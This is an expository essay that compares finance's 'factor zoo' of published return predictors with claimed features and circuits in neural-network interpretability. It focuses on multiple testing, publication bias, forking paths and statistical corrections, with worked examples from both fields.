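# What Finance's Factor Zoo Teaches About Claimed Features in Neural Networks

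## Factors in finance and features in neural networks

In financial economics, a factor is a characteristic or portfolio that, according to some study, explains or predicts differences in returns between stocks. Examples include company size and a stock's price rise over the past year. Economists have published several hundred factors since the 1960s, a collection nicknamed the "factor zoo". They have disputed for more than a decade how many of these factors are real.

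Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field. Its researchers try to work out how the numbers inside trained neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots, produce the output. Like finance researchers, they search very widely, report what looks strong, and have produced long lists of findings. Some of these findings are features, which are properties of the input that a network supposedly represents internally. Others are circuits, which are parts of a network that supposedly carry out some behaviour.

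The similarity between factors in finance and features in neural networks is easy to overstate. The two literatures developed separately, and most of the parallels between them are inferences that neither field has established. A comparison should start with what a single finding looks like in each field.

### Building one factor

A long-short portfolio is built from a characteristic that anyone can compute, such as book-to-market, which is a company's value in its own accounts divided by its value on the stock market. Each month, a researcher ranks all listed stocks by this ratio, buys the tenth with the highest ratios, and sells short the tenth with the lowest. Selling short means borrowing shares, selling them, and buying them back later, which makes money if their price falls. The portfolio's return for the month is the return on the first group minus the return on the second. A test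 uses only the resulting column of monthly returns, in which the general ups and downs of the market largely cancel.

Suppose the column runs for 600 months, or fifty years, with an average of 0.5% a month and a standard deviation of 4%. A typical month's swing is then eight times as large as the average an economist hopes to detect. Averaging over many months tames the noise: the standard error of the average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of months. The t-statistic is the estimate divided by its standard error:

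t = 0.5 / (4 / √600) = 0.5 / 0.163 ≈ 3.1

Economists compare this number with what they would expect under a null, the stated case in which there is nothing to find. For a long-short portfolio, the null is a true average return of zero. If the null holds and monthly returns are roughly independent, the t-statistic will be beyond 2 in either direction about one time in 20, and beyond 3.1 about one time in 500. By convention, economists call anything beyond about 2 "significant". Ten years of the same returns would have given only 1.4. The strategy would be just as good, but there would be less history to test it on, and economists have to wait for more.

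Portfolios are useful because they turn weak predictability into returns large enough for an investor to notice. *Discount Rates*, John Cochrane's 2011 presidential address to the American Finance Association, gives the momentum effect as an example. A stock's return last year explains about 1% of the variation in its return this year, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.1. Last year's winners rose by about 100%, and about a tenth of that gain carries over, so a portfolio of winners earns about 10% a year.

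A high average return may be a reward for risk, so it is not a puzzle by itself. The capital asset pricing model (CAPM), the standard theory from the 1960s on, holds that a stock should earn more only if it swings more with the market, a sensitivity called beta. Cochrane plotted ten portfolios that Eugene Fama and Kenneth French had sorted by book-to-market ratio, using monthly data from 1963 to 2010. Average returns rose with the ratio, but the betas were about the same for all ten portfolios. Fama and French also found that high-ratio stocks rise and fall together, and that a stock's exposure to this common movement accounts for much of its return.

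The word "factor" thus covers two claims. The weaker claim is that a characteristic predicts returns. The stronger claim is that a common movement explains the prediction. When a paper makes only the weaker claim, "predictor" is the safer word.

### The zoo and its catalogues

Fama and French's model, with factors for the market, size and value (high book-to-market), brought some order in the 1990s. By 2011, Cochrane thought that order had been lost. He listed momentum, accruals, equity issues, credit risk and many other strategies whose returns the model did not explain, asked which carried independent information, and said "we must address the factor zoo". He also pointed out that the usual method, sorting stocks into groups, could not answer that question. Sorting works for one characteristic at a time but not for 27 at once, because even splitting the stocks in half on each characteristic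 would create 134 million groups, far more than there are stocks.

Harvey, Liu and Zhu (2014), in *and the Cross-Section of Expected Returns*, took the first big census of factors, cataloguing 316 from 313 papers, 63 of them still working papers. They included the paper that first proposed or tested a factor, but not the hundreds that retested factors in other countries or periods. They also left out effects confined to a small group of stocks or a short period. But they kept near-duplicates, such as two indices of how hard it is for a firm to raise money, which are probably highly correlated. By this count, economists published about one new factor a year between 1980 and 1991, about five a year until 2003, and around 18 a year over the next nine years.

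Five years later, *A Census of the Factor Zoo* (Harvey and Liu, 2019) reported 382 factors in its main count and "over 400" in its abstract. Harvey and Liu put the whole list in a public spreadsheet, with columns for each factor's t-statistic and sample, and invited anyone to add to it. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) describes another catalogue, which covers 319 characteristics from 153 papers. Chen and Zimmermann rebuilt the portfolios for these characteristics and released their data and code. The totals differ because the two catalogues use different inclusion criteria. More importantly, economists who doubt the literature can download the data and do their own calculations.

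All these catalogues list factors that were published, or nearly were, but omit the others that economists tried. Harvey and colleagues illustrate this with an invented example in which researchers try 700 factors and publish 100. Of the published factors, 50 are false, while 100 true ones go unnoticed among the 600 that failed. Multiple testing is testing many hypotheses at once, so that some pass by chance. Data mining is searching many candidates for a strong result with no prior hypothesis. The false discovery rate is the expected share of reported discoveries that are false, and in the example that share is half. The family-wise error rate, a stricter measure, is the probability of at least one false discovery among all the tests, and a literature like the one in the example could not keep it low.

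Two more terms come from attempts to fix the factor zoo. An out-of-sample test measures a factor on data not used to find or choose it. Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate toward the average of its group, because luck probably explains some of the size of the most striking result in a large batch.

### Directions, latents, probes and circuits

A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, called activations, and each position in the list belongs to one neuron. Neurons can be hard to interpret individually because one neuron may respond to several unrelated kinds of text. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, a report from the AI company Anthropic, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) found that one neuron in their small model responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and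 Korean text.

Their preferred explanation was that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. Each combination is a direction, or vector, in the space of activations. A researcher measures how strongly a feature is present on a token by projecting the activations onto the feature's vector, which gives a single number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a long survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), treats the idea that features are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings and fails in others.

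A researcher who already has a property in mind, such as whether a token is a noun, can look for its direction with a probe. A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that learns to predict the property from activations. The researcher must supply labeled examples to train it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It is a small separate network that researchers train to rebuild activations out of a large dictionary of parts, using only a few parts at a time. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of numbers z, most of them zero. A decoder then multiplies each nonzero number by a fixed direction and adds up the results to get the reconstruction ĥ. In the standard version, training minimises

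‖h − ĥ‖² + λ (|z₁| + |z₂| + …)

where the first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes activity, and the researcher sets the balance between them with λ. Each unit of the dictionary is a latent. A latent comes with a direction and with a record of the tokens on which it was active, but without a name. Somebody has to look at it and decide what, if anything, it stands for.

Circuits are claims about how a network's parts work together. In a graph of the network, with components as nodes and the flow of information as edges, a circuit is a subset that supposedly carries out a behaviour. One much-studied behaviour is finishing a sentence like "Anna and Paul went out, and Anna gave the keys to" with the right name. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers usually judge a circuit by whether it recovers the full model's performance on a set of examples of the behaviour.

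### What counts as evidence

The most common evidence for a latent is its top-activating examples, the passages on which it is most active. If they all concern legal contracts, for instance, the researcher labels the latent "legal contracts". Nobody can label thousands of latents by hand, so a language model often writes the descriptions, and an auto-interpretability score measures how well each description predicts when its latent is active. However, the top examples show only the strongest activations, and a label that fits them may fit the weaker ones badly.

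Predicting labels is another kind of evidence. If a probe can pick out nouns in text it has never seen, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a standing limitation of simple probes, which detect correlations rather than causes.

Researchers therefore put most weight on interventions. They change an internal activation, by adding a direction, removing it or swapping in a value from another input, and measure the effect on the output. Barez and colleagues give the example of a neuron that is strongly active on the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere. It counts as representing blue only if changing it also moves the output toward or away from blue things. Their definition requires a feature both to predict a concept and to have a causal effect on its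 expression.

The difference between information a probe can read and information the network uses looks much like the difference between a variable that predicts returns and a factor that explains them. But interpretability researchers have better tools for testing it, because they can change one feature in a network, hold everything else fixed and rerun the network in an afternoon. Economists can't raise a company's book-to-market ratio and rerun the last fifty years with everything else unchanged.

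Even so, a successful intervention on a direction may not fully explain the behavior it changes. The best-known named direction is the one for refusal, which Arditi and colleagues found in 2024. Adding or removing it makes a model more or less likely to decline a request. Barez and colleagues caution that this does not make it the only representation of refusal in the model, or a complete one. Other structures that nobody has found yet may have the same effect. The general question is identifiability, which is whether the available evidence could single out one explanation even with unlimited data.

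### Candidates and claims

A latent in an SAE dictionary is only a candidate, whereas a published factor is a claim that somebody argued for with a t-statistic and usually got past a referee. The closest equivalent to a latent in finance is a portfolio that a computer has formed from some accounting variable and that nobody has yet looked at. So even though the latents in a dictionary can outnumber the 316 factors by thousands to one, it doesn't follow that interpretability has a zoo thousands of times larger.

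Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion sets of activations from 512 neurons in a one-layer model. Their dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072. They concentrated on one with 4,096 latents and made specific claims about only a few of them, arguing in detail that these were genuine causal units. They also argued more broadly that the typical latent was interpretable. The largest dictionary had 32 times as many latents for the same small model because the researchers had chosen that size before training began.

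Later dictionaries are far bigger. Barez and colleagues report in their survey that SAEs have now recovered "millions of distinct features", but they also warn that many extracted features may be non-causal or illusory, and that the outcome of training is sensitive to the random starting point. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of five sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Google DeepMind (2025) reports training more than a trillion parameters in total for the project. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides a similar set for several of the Chinese Qwen models. Anyone can now browse thousands of candidate features without training an SAE.

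Papers would be a better proxy for claims, and their number has also grown. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) searched the Web of Science database for "mechanistic interpretability" and found 3 publications for 2022, 9 for 2023 and 23 for 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) reported 100 papers on the topic across three venues in 2025, after 3.7-fold growth. These counts come from different sources and do not form one series. They also do not measure how many features or circuits each paper reported.

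Apparently no one has counted the claimed features, at least not in a form that resembles finance's catalogues of factors. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) comes closest in breadth. It started from 199 records, kept 138 studies with a cutoff of 12 October 2026, and classified them by the design of their dictionaries and what the researchers did with the features, but it counts studies rather than individual claims. *Position* (2026), which argues that researchers should disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims, comes closest in method because it audits individual papers against fixed criteria and publishes the evidence for each judgement. Its main audit table covers ten papers. Public sites such as Neuronpedia let users browse latents, which are candidate features, but they don't catalogue the claims researchers have made.

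Harvey and Liu recorded a t-statistic for each factor wherever they could, so others can plot the distribution and ask what sort of search would have produced it. Researchers can't do the same for named directions and circuits, because no comparable list of statistics exists and it is not obvious which statistic to record. Bricken and colleagues reported that they had looked for an easily measured quantity that would show whether an SAE was working, but had found nothing satisfactory.

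| | Factors in finance | Features and circuits in networks |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of claim | A characteristic or portfolio that predicts or explains differences in stock returns | A direction or latent that stands for a property; a circuit that carries out a behaviour |
| Data | One history of returns, often about 600 months, which grows by a month every month | Activations, which researchers can generate in almost any quantity |
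| Search space | Accounting, price and economic variables, and the ways of combining them | Directions at every layer, latents in every dictionary, subsets of components |
| Usual test | A t-statistic against a null of zero average return | Top-activating examples, accuracy on labels, or the effect of an intervention, with no common threshold |

The row on data needs a qualification, because more activations from one model only make estimates about that model more precise. The evidence for a claim about language models in general still depends on how many networks the researcher examined. An interpretability paper with two models may therefore have weaker evidence for a general claim than an economist with fifty years of data.

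Interpretability researchers seldom look to finance for precedents for their problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) draws on neuroimaging. Its title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which Craig Bennett and colleagues scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent activity because they had run thousands of tests without correcting for the number. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which examines how far evidence for circuits depends on the analyst's choices, cites psychology's best-known paper on undisclosed flexibility in data analysis. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), by the statisticians Maleki, Sen and colleagues, does mention finance, listing it with genomics, neuroscience and medical imaging as fields changed by methods for very many variables. It also discusses explainable AI as another place to apply such methods.

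## How searching many candidates produces findings by chance

Readers see a finding only after someone has picked it out, and the picking tends to make it look stronger than it is. Chen and Zimmermann split any reported effect, such as a factor's average return, into three parts:

reported effect = true effect + author error + sampling error

Sampling error is statistical noise, such as a run of good months that happened to fall within the years studied. Author error covers mistakes, deliberate or not, that have nothing to do with economics. If economists published every effect they measured, these errors would ideally cancel out, and the average reported effect would match the average true effect. But they mostly publish large measured effects, which can be large because the true effect is large or because errors inflated the measurement. Published results therefore contain too many upward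 errors, and their average is too high even if every author is honest and every calculation is right.

How much too high depends on how strong the true effects are. Measured in standard errors, a factor's t-statistic is its true return plus a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose economists make no mistakes and publish a factor whenever its t-statistic is above 2. Four kinds of factor would fare as follows:

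| True return, in standard errors | Share published | Average published t-statistic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2.4 |
| 1 | 16% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.8 |
| 4 | 98% | 4.1 |

Once published, a worthless factor looks almost the same as one with a true return of 1. The strongest factor is hardly inflated, because it would nearly always have passed anyway. The inflation therefore depends on the mix of weak and strong factors among everything economists tried. Knowing that journals filter their results isn't enough to estimate it, because most of the weak factors were never published.

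### The best of 32,768

In interpretability, the same filter can operate inside a single study. Take an SAE with 32,768 latents and a set of 300 film reviews, half positive and half negative. A researcher averages each latent's activation over each review and correlates the result with the label. Suppose that no latent has anything to do with sentiment. A test at the 5% level still passes about 5% of them:

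32,768 × 0.05 ≈ 1,638

The researcher now has 1,638 "sentiment latents", all of them false.

The best of these will look impressive. With 300 reviews, the correlation between two unrelated quantities has a standard error of about 1/√299, or 0.058, and the 5% test passes anything beyond about 0.11 in either direction. The likely size of the largest correlation is the level that only one latent in 32,768 should exceed. For a normal distribution, that level is 4.17 standard errors:

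4.17 × 0.058 ≈ 0.24

(On average the largest is slightly higher, just under 0.25.) Anyone who tested that latent alone would get a t-statistic above 4 and a probability under the null of about 1 in 33,000, which is what we should expect from the best of 33,000 worthless candidates.

A dictionary of a million latents would raise the largest chance correlation only to about 0.28. The number of examples has a much larger effect. With the original dictionary and 30,000 reviews, the largest chance correlation falls to about 0.024. But the number of false positives stays at 1,638, because the correlation needed for significance at the 5% level shrinks too. More text therefore protects researchers from chance findings only if they require a large correlation, not just a significant one.

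Latents in real dictionaries overlap, which leaves the expected number of false positives at 1,638 but makes the actual number vary more. Most latents are also zero on most text, so a few reviews can determine a correlation, and the normal distribution poorly approximates the extremes. Reading examples instead of computing correlations doesn't avoid the problem. If coin flips decided the labels, a latent's ten most active reviews would all share a label one time in 512. That would happen for about 64 latents in this dictionary, and each would look like a clean detector of praise or complaint to someone reading its top ten examples.

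By similar arithmetic, an economist would have to try about 20 worthless strategies to expect one t-statistic beyond 2, about 16,000 to expect one beyond 4, and about 500 million to expect one beyond 6. Chen and Zimmermann use this reasoning to argue that luck can't have produced the strongest published predictors. They give 50 billion for a t-statistic beyond 6, but the probability they quote implies 500 million, which is still far more strategies than economists could plausibly have tried by hand.

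*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, from December 2025, demonstrates this with BERT, an early language model from Google. The researchers gave BERT random weights, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. At each layer, they extracted the principal components, which are the directions along which these averages vary most, and correlated each component with the sentences' sentiment labels. They then mapped the results by layer and component, colouring in those that passed a 5% significance test, and the map showed apparent sentiment components.

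The researchers left out any correction for the number of tests to copy the mistake in the original salmon study. They call this the easy case because a standard correction fixes the mistake. But they also trained a probe on the same random activations, and it predicted sentiment with some success on sentences it had not seen. This probably wasn't luck, because random layers scramble the words of a sentence without erasing them, so a word like "awful" can still leave a trace that the probe can detect. The probe's accuracy may be real, but it would be wrong to conclude from it that the network computes sentiment. Correcting for the number of tests can't prevent that error, so the harder cases call for a comparison with random networks.

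### More analyses than candidates

These calculations assume one test per candidate, but a researcher can usually test the same candidate in many reasonable ways. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken call this the "garden of forking paths". If a researcher tries ten independent analyses of a worthless candidate, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass at the 5% level. Even an honest researcher can get a false finding this way, by making sensible choices after seeing some of the results.

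*Nonstandard Errors* (Menkveld, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such choices can change a result. In the study, 164 research teams tested the same six hypotheses on the same 720 million trade records, which covered 17 years of trading in a European stock-index future. Each hypothesis concerned a yearly trend, such as whether the market had become more or less efficient. The teams worked separately and chose their own measures. They had no reason to hunt for significant results, because the organisers had promised co-authorship to everyone who finished.

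The typical team found that market efficiency fell by 1.1% a year, but the middle half of the estimates ran from a fall of 6.2% to a rise of 0.5%. Menkveld and colleagues call this spread of 6.7 percentage points the nonstandard error. The ordinary standard error of a typical team, 2.5%, would by itself imply a spread of about 3.4 points, so the choice of method added at least as much uncertainty as the sampling of the data. Teams disagreed even on a simple question, the trend in clients' share of trading. The records already marked whether each trade was for a client, yet the estimates had a spread of 1.2 points around a typical fall of 3.3%.

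Teams with more seniority and stronger records did not agree with each other more overall, though results varied less among papers that outside reviewers rated more highly. The spread fell by 47% over four rounds as teams read reviewers' comments and the five best-rated papers. Most teams underestimated how much their results would differ. For nearly every hypothesis, this remained true even after the organisers trimmed the most extreme estimates, which included one of +74,491% a year.

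The number of possible analyses grows quickly because choices multiply. For the hypothesis about clients' trading revenue, Menkveld and colleagues identified nine main choices, each with two to four options, which together allow 6,912 analyses. Analyses of the same data tend to agree, so these provide fewer than 6,912 independent chances of a false positive. The organisers estimated that the 164 teams' results were equivalent to between 21 and 86 independent tests, depending on the hypothesis. Even 21 independent tests at the 5% level would give a nonexistent effect a 66% chance of appearing significant at least once.

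A spread of this kind becomes a bias only when a researcher explores several paths and reports the most striking result. In the decomposition, the choice of path then behaves like another error term that selection pushes upward, although it is neither sampling noise nor necessarily a mistake. Its effect is hard to detect afterwards. Chen and Zimmermann found that their rebuilt portfolios had, on average, the same t-statistics as the original papers, and concluded that author error was close to zero. But they followed the original papers' methods, so we can't tell from the match how many other methods the original authors tried first.

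Coqueret (2024), in *Forking paths in financial economics*, had one researcher deliberately run many paths. In a study of forecasts of the stock market's overall return, each additional choice widened the average range of t-statistics by at least 30%. If that rate compounds, five choices make the range almost four times as wide. The choice of historical period mattered a great deal, but some choices, such as replacing an ordinary regression with a more refined estimator, hardly mattered.

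Coqueret then asked how high a t-statistic the seemingly strongest factor would need to stand out from the rest. The usual method, bootstrapping, redraws the same data many times at random to see how large the results can get by luck, and it gave a hurdle of 4.5. When Coqueret used forking paths instead of redrawn samples, the hurdle rose to at least 8.2, which few factors reach. That seems too high for a measure of luck. Returns may truly differ across periods and definitions, so the paths mix real variation with noise, and Coqueret concedes that a hurdle this high will reject many real factors.

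### Choices in the study of networks

Interpretability researchers face at least as many choices. To test a claim that a direction represents politeness, they can look for the direction at any of 26 layers, and read it from the last token, from every token, or from an average. They can use either of two sets of prompts, and measure the effect by probability, by accuracy, or by the gap between two candidate words. They can remove the direction in three ways, and add it to the activations at any of five steering strengths (multiples of the direction). These choices alone allow 7,020 versions of the study, about as many as in the trading-revenue example. Nobody has run an experiment like Menkveld's for directions, with many teams studying one network, so we don't know how much their answers would differ.

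The evidence is better for circuits. To test whether a circuit recovers the full model's performance, researchers usually ablate, or switch off, everything outside it. They can set a component's activation to zero, add noise to it, replace it with an average, or swap in its value from another input. They also choose whether to ablate whole components or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every token. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, counted six such choices, in addition to the choice of metric, and found that no two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same set of choices.

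Their main example was the circuit that Kevin Wang and colleagues had found in GPT-2 for the name-completion task, the one in which Anna gives the keys to Paul. The score for this circuit uses logits, the raw numbers that a model assigns to each possible next word:

faithfulness = 100 × (right name's logit − wrong name's logit, circuit alone) / (the same difference, full model)

Wang's team had reported a score of 87%. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead of whole components, the score rose substantially. In the version that best matched Wang's own description of the circuit, the typical score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit gave the right name a larger advantage than the full model did. Swapping in values from other inputs, or ablating at every token, lowered the score. Averaging the percentages for individual prompts gave much higher scores than taking one percentage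 of the averages. Scores also differed greatly between prompts, which the 87% did not show, and a few prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some of these choices change the question being asked. Miller and colleagues showed this with tiny networks compiled from known programs, whose correct circuits are therefore known. In one network, a connection carried only information about the position of each token. Setting it to zero broke the network, but replacing its value with one from another input did no harm, because positions are the same in every input. So the connection belongs to the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. Once the researchers used the same definition for the search and the answer key, all three automatic search methods they tried found the correct circuit perfectly. This is reassuring about the methods, but it also means that a report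 of a circuit is incomplete without its ablation method. The order of averaging is harder to defend as a change in the question. It looks more like a discretionary choice that can inflate a result.

More recently, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, studied how much the circuit itself changes. They tested a popular family of automatic methods, which includes EAP-IG, on three standard tasks in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters. These methods use gradients to estimate how much each connection in a network matters, instead of cutting each one in turn, and keep the connections with the highest scores. The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections the circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

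Redrawing the examples at random from the same dataset gave an average overlap of 0.56. At that level, two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. New examples from the same source gave 0.79, and reworded prompts gave 0.80. Redrawing may have lowered the overlap more than using new examples did partly because a redrawn dataset contains many repeats, so it holds less information than a new one of the same size.

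Changes of method could make a much larger difference. On a task about choosing a later year, one change of settings in the instruction-tuned Llama model produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.086 with the reference circuit. On the name-completion task, another variant had an overlap of 0.071. However, the circuits were small, with between 3 and 33 connections across all the settings, and an overlap of 0.071 meant one shared connection between a circuit of nine and a circuit of six. The name-completion circuits in that model were also poor, since their answers differed from the full model's on at least 69% of examples. Instability among bad circuits is little evidence about whether a good circuit would be stable. The year task is more worrying because its two circuits were almost equally accurate, with errors on about 20% of examples, yet shared only three connections.

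Méloux and colleagues trace part of the problem to variation in the scores. They calculated the exact effect of cutting each connection, one example at a time, and found that it often varied across examples by about half its average size. The fast approximation varied more, often by more than its average size. Averaging over 100 examples cuts such noise to a tenth, but the last step keeps only the connections that score above a cutoff, so a small remaining error can change whether a borderline connection is included. Economists face the same effect when a factor's t-statistic moves from 1.9 to 2.1, past the usual cutoff of about 2. The researchers add that the core of the circuit might stay stable while its periphery changes, and their measure wouldn't show this because it counts every connection equally.

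### What stays in the drawer

The failed attempts behind a published result are called the file drawer, after the place where researchers supposedly leave them. Coqueret cites an experiment by Chopra and colleagues in which about 500 researchers rated studies with null results as less publishable, lower in quality and less important than otherwise identical studies with significant results. Researchers who expect such ratings have a good reason not to write up their null results.

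Nobody knows how many factors economists tried and abandoned. Chen and Zimmermann address this with a model in which journals publish some fixed fraction of results with t-statistics above 2 and none below. The fraction cancels out of the calculation, so they can use the published t-statistics alone to estimate how widely the true effects vary. But they have to assume a shape for the whole distribution of t-statistics, including the unobserved part below 2.

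The harm from searching many candidates also seems to vary within finance. Economists have long tried to forecast the equity premium, the stock market's extra return over safe assets. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov re-examined 21 forecasting variables that the original papers reported had worked in real time. By Chen and Zimmermann's count, only ten kept the same sign, six were significant at the 5% level, and none at the 1% level. Some of the differences from the original results came from different starting dates, but Chen and Zimmermann think luck could readily explain the original results. They suspect that the literature on individual stocks is unusually reliable because its data are widely available and its methods are simple and standardised.

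Almost no one has measured how many interpretability results go unpublished, partly because the published findings share no common statistic from which to estimate the number. Unlike readers of finance papers, readers of interpretability papers usually know how many latents the researcher could choose from, because the size of an SAE's dictionary is usually public. But they rarely know how many layers, prompt sets or steering strengths the researcher tried before settling on the ones in the paper. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its proposed statistical standards, on the grounds that exploration is for generating hypotheses. That is fair, but it helps readers only if researchers say which of their runs were exploratory.

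## Corrections for multiple tests

Researchers who test many candidates usually require stronger evidence for each one, and statisticians have several rules, based on p-values, for deciding how much stronger. A p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis holds, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. A t-statistic of 2 corresponds to a p-value of about 5%, and a t-statistic of 3 to about 0.27%.

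### Four rules and ten p-values

Take M tests, sort their p-values from smallest to largest, and let b be a test's place in that order. Choose a tolerable error rate α, here 5%. Four common rules then pick out the discoveries as follows:

- Bonferroni: every test with a p-value of at most α/M is a discovery.
- Holm: start from the smallest p-value and compare each in turn with α/(M + 1 − b). Stop at the first one that is too large. Everything before it is a discovery.
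- Benjamini-Hochberg: start from the largest p-value and compare each in turn with bα/M. Stop at the first one that is small enough. That test and all those with smaller p-values are discoveries.
- Benjamini-Yekutieli: do the same with a lower cutoff, bα/(M × c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M.

The Bonferroni and Holm corrections control the family-wise error rate, the probability of even one false discovery. Under Bonferroni, each of M worthless candidates has at most an α/M chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most the sum of these chances, α. Holm's rule can be slightly less strict because, once the smallest p-value has passed, at most M − 1 candidates can still be worthless unless an error has already occurred.

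The other two rules control the false discovery rate. At a cutoff of p, a researcher should expect at most pM false discoveries. Benjamini-Hochberg uses the largest cutoff at which pM divided by the number of discoveries is at most α.

Harvey and colleagues illustrate three of the rules with ten invented t-statistics, similar in size to those economists report. With Benjamini-Hochberg added, the p-values and cutoffs are as follows, in percent:

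| Place | t-statistic | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg | Benjamini-Yekutieli |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.34 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 4.56 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 2.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 2.00 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 2.63 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 1.02 |
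| 7 | 2.49 | 1.28 | 0.50 | 1.25 | 3.50 | 1.19 |
| 8 | 2.21 | 2.71 | 0.50 | 1.67 | 4.00 | 1.37 |
| 9 | 2.17 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 4.50 | 1.54 |
| 10 | 1.99 | 4.66 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 1.71 |
| Discoveries | | | 3 | 4 | 10 | 6 |

All ten results would pass an ordinary 5% test. Under Holm's method, the fifth p-value is above its cutoff by 0.01 percentage points. The sixth result then fails too, even though its p-value is below its own cutoff, because every result after the first failure also fails.

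Benjamini-Hochberg changes nothing here because a whole list passes whenever its largest p-value is below 5%. A list of published factors nearly meets this condition, since journals have already removed most of the failures. A correction works only if M includes those failures. If the ten tests were the survivors of 200 attempts, and the other 190 had p-values above 5%, Benjamini-Hochberg would give three discoveries and the other rules would give two each.

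*Backtesting* (Harvey and Liu, 2015) applies the same rules to trading strategies, and one of its examples shows another oddity. The six p-values are 0.5%, 0.9%, 1.28%, 1.35%, 4.5% and 6%. Under Benjamini-Yekutieli, the first three are above their own cutoffs, but the fourth is just below its cutoff of 1.36%, so all four count as discoveries. Bonferroni allows one and Holm two. When researchers control the false discovery rate, whether a finding counts as a discovery depends on the other results tested with it. An interpretability researcher could help some doubtful latents pass by testing them alongside a few dozen obvious ones, such as latents for punctuation marks.

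The choice between the two error rates depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Harvey and Liu compare family-wise control to the standards of a space mission, where one failed part can be catastrophic, and suggest that an asset manager with many strategies can tolerate a few that don't work. By the same reasoning, someone browsing an SAE dictionary for ideas could accept a false discovery rate of 10%, but someone relying on a single latent to detect deception in a deployed model probably shouldn't.

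### Dependence between tests

Factors overlap, as do latents, so their tests may depend on one another. Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence. Benjamini-Hochberg's guarantee covers independent tests and some kinds of positive dependence. Benjamini-Yekutieli covers every kind of dependence but requires the divisor c, which is 2.9 for ten tests, 6.3 for 316 factors and 11 for a dictionary of 32,768 latents.

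Dependence can also make a correction too strict. If all the tests were copies of one test, no correction would be necessary, but Bonferroni would still divide the significance threshold by M, the number of tests. To check how much this could matter, Harvey and colleagues counted only the 113 factors in their catalogue that represent a risk common to many stocks, which lowered the t-statistic required under Holm from 3.64 to 3.29. They also examined a commercial database of more than 400 factors and found an average correlation of only 0.15 between factor returns, so accounting for overlap probably wouldn't make many weak factors significant.

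A researcher with the raw data can measure the dependence between tests instead of assuming the worst case. In the film-review example, the researcher would shuffle the sentiment labels at random, recompute all 32,768 correlations and record the largest. After repeating this a thousand times, the researcher would set the cutoff at the level that the largest correlation exceeded in only 5% of the shuffles. Shuffling the labels leaves the overlaps between latents intact, so the cutoff accounts for them. Harvey and colleagues could not resample returns for their catalogue because they often had only one published t-statistic per factor. Interpretability researchers nearly always have the data, so they have little reason to use Benjamini-Yekutieli, which would make the threshold eleven times stricter.

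### The hurdle of 3.0

Harvey and colleagues applied three of the rules to the published t-statistics in their catalogue of 316 factors. They first treated the catalogue as a complete record of everything economists had tried, which they knew to be false. They then estimated how many tests were missing by working back from the published t-statistics to a distribution for all the factors tried. By this estimate, 71% of the factors that economists had tried were missing from view. The required t-statistics, as of 2012, and the number of significant published factors that failed each rule were:

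| Rule | Required t, no missing tests | Required t, with missing tests | Failures among 296 significant factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni, 5% | 3.78 | 4.01 | 158 |
| Holm, 5% | 3.64 | 3.96 | 142 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 1% | 3.39 | 3.68 | 132 |
| Benjamini-Yekutieli, 5% | 2.78 | 3.18 | 80 |

The Bonferroni requirement rises as economists publish more factors, and Harvey and colleagues projected that it would reach 4.00 by 2032 even if no tests were missing from the count. The Benjamini-Yekutieli requirement has been roughly stable since 2010 because it depends on the proportion of strong results as well as the number of tests. Some famous factors, including value and momentum, passed every rule, but size, one of the three factors in Fama and French's model, passed none.

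Harvey and colleagues built a second model that allows for correlated returns. In this model, a factor's true average return is zero with some probability, and otherwise comes from an exponential distribution, in which large returns are rarer than small ones. They assumed that economists publish a factor only if its t-statistic exceeds 1.96, and that half of the marginal results, those between 1.96 and 2.57, go unpublished. They then chose the settings that best reproduced the number of published factors and the spread of their t-statistics. With a correlation of 0.2 between factors, the best fit was that economists had tried 1,378 factors, 44% of which had a true average return of zero. Keeping the false discovery rate at 1% then required a t-statistic of at least 2.95.

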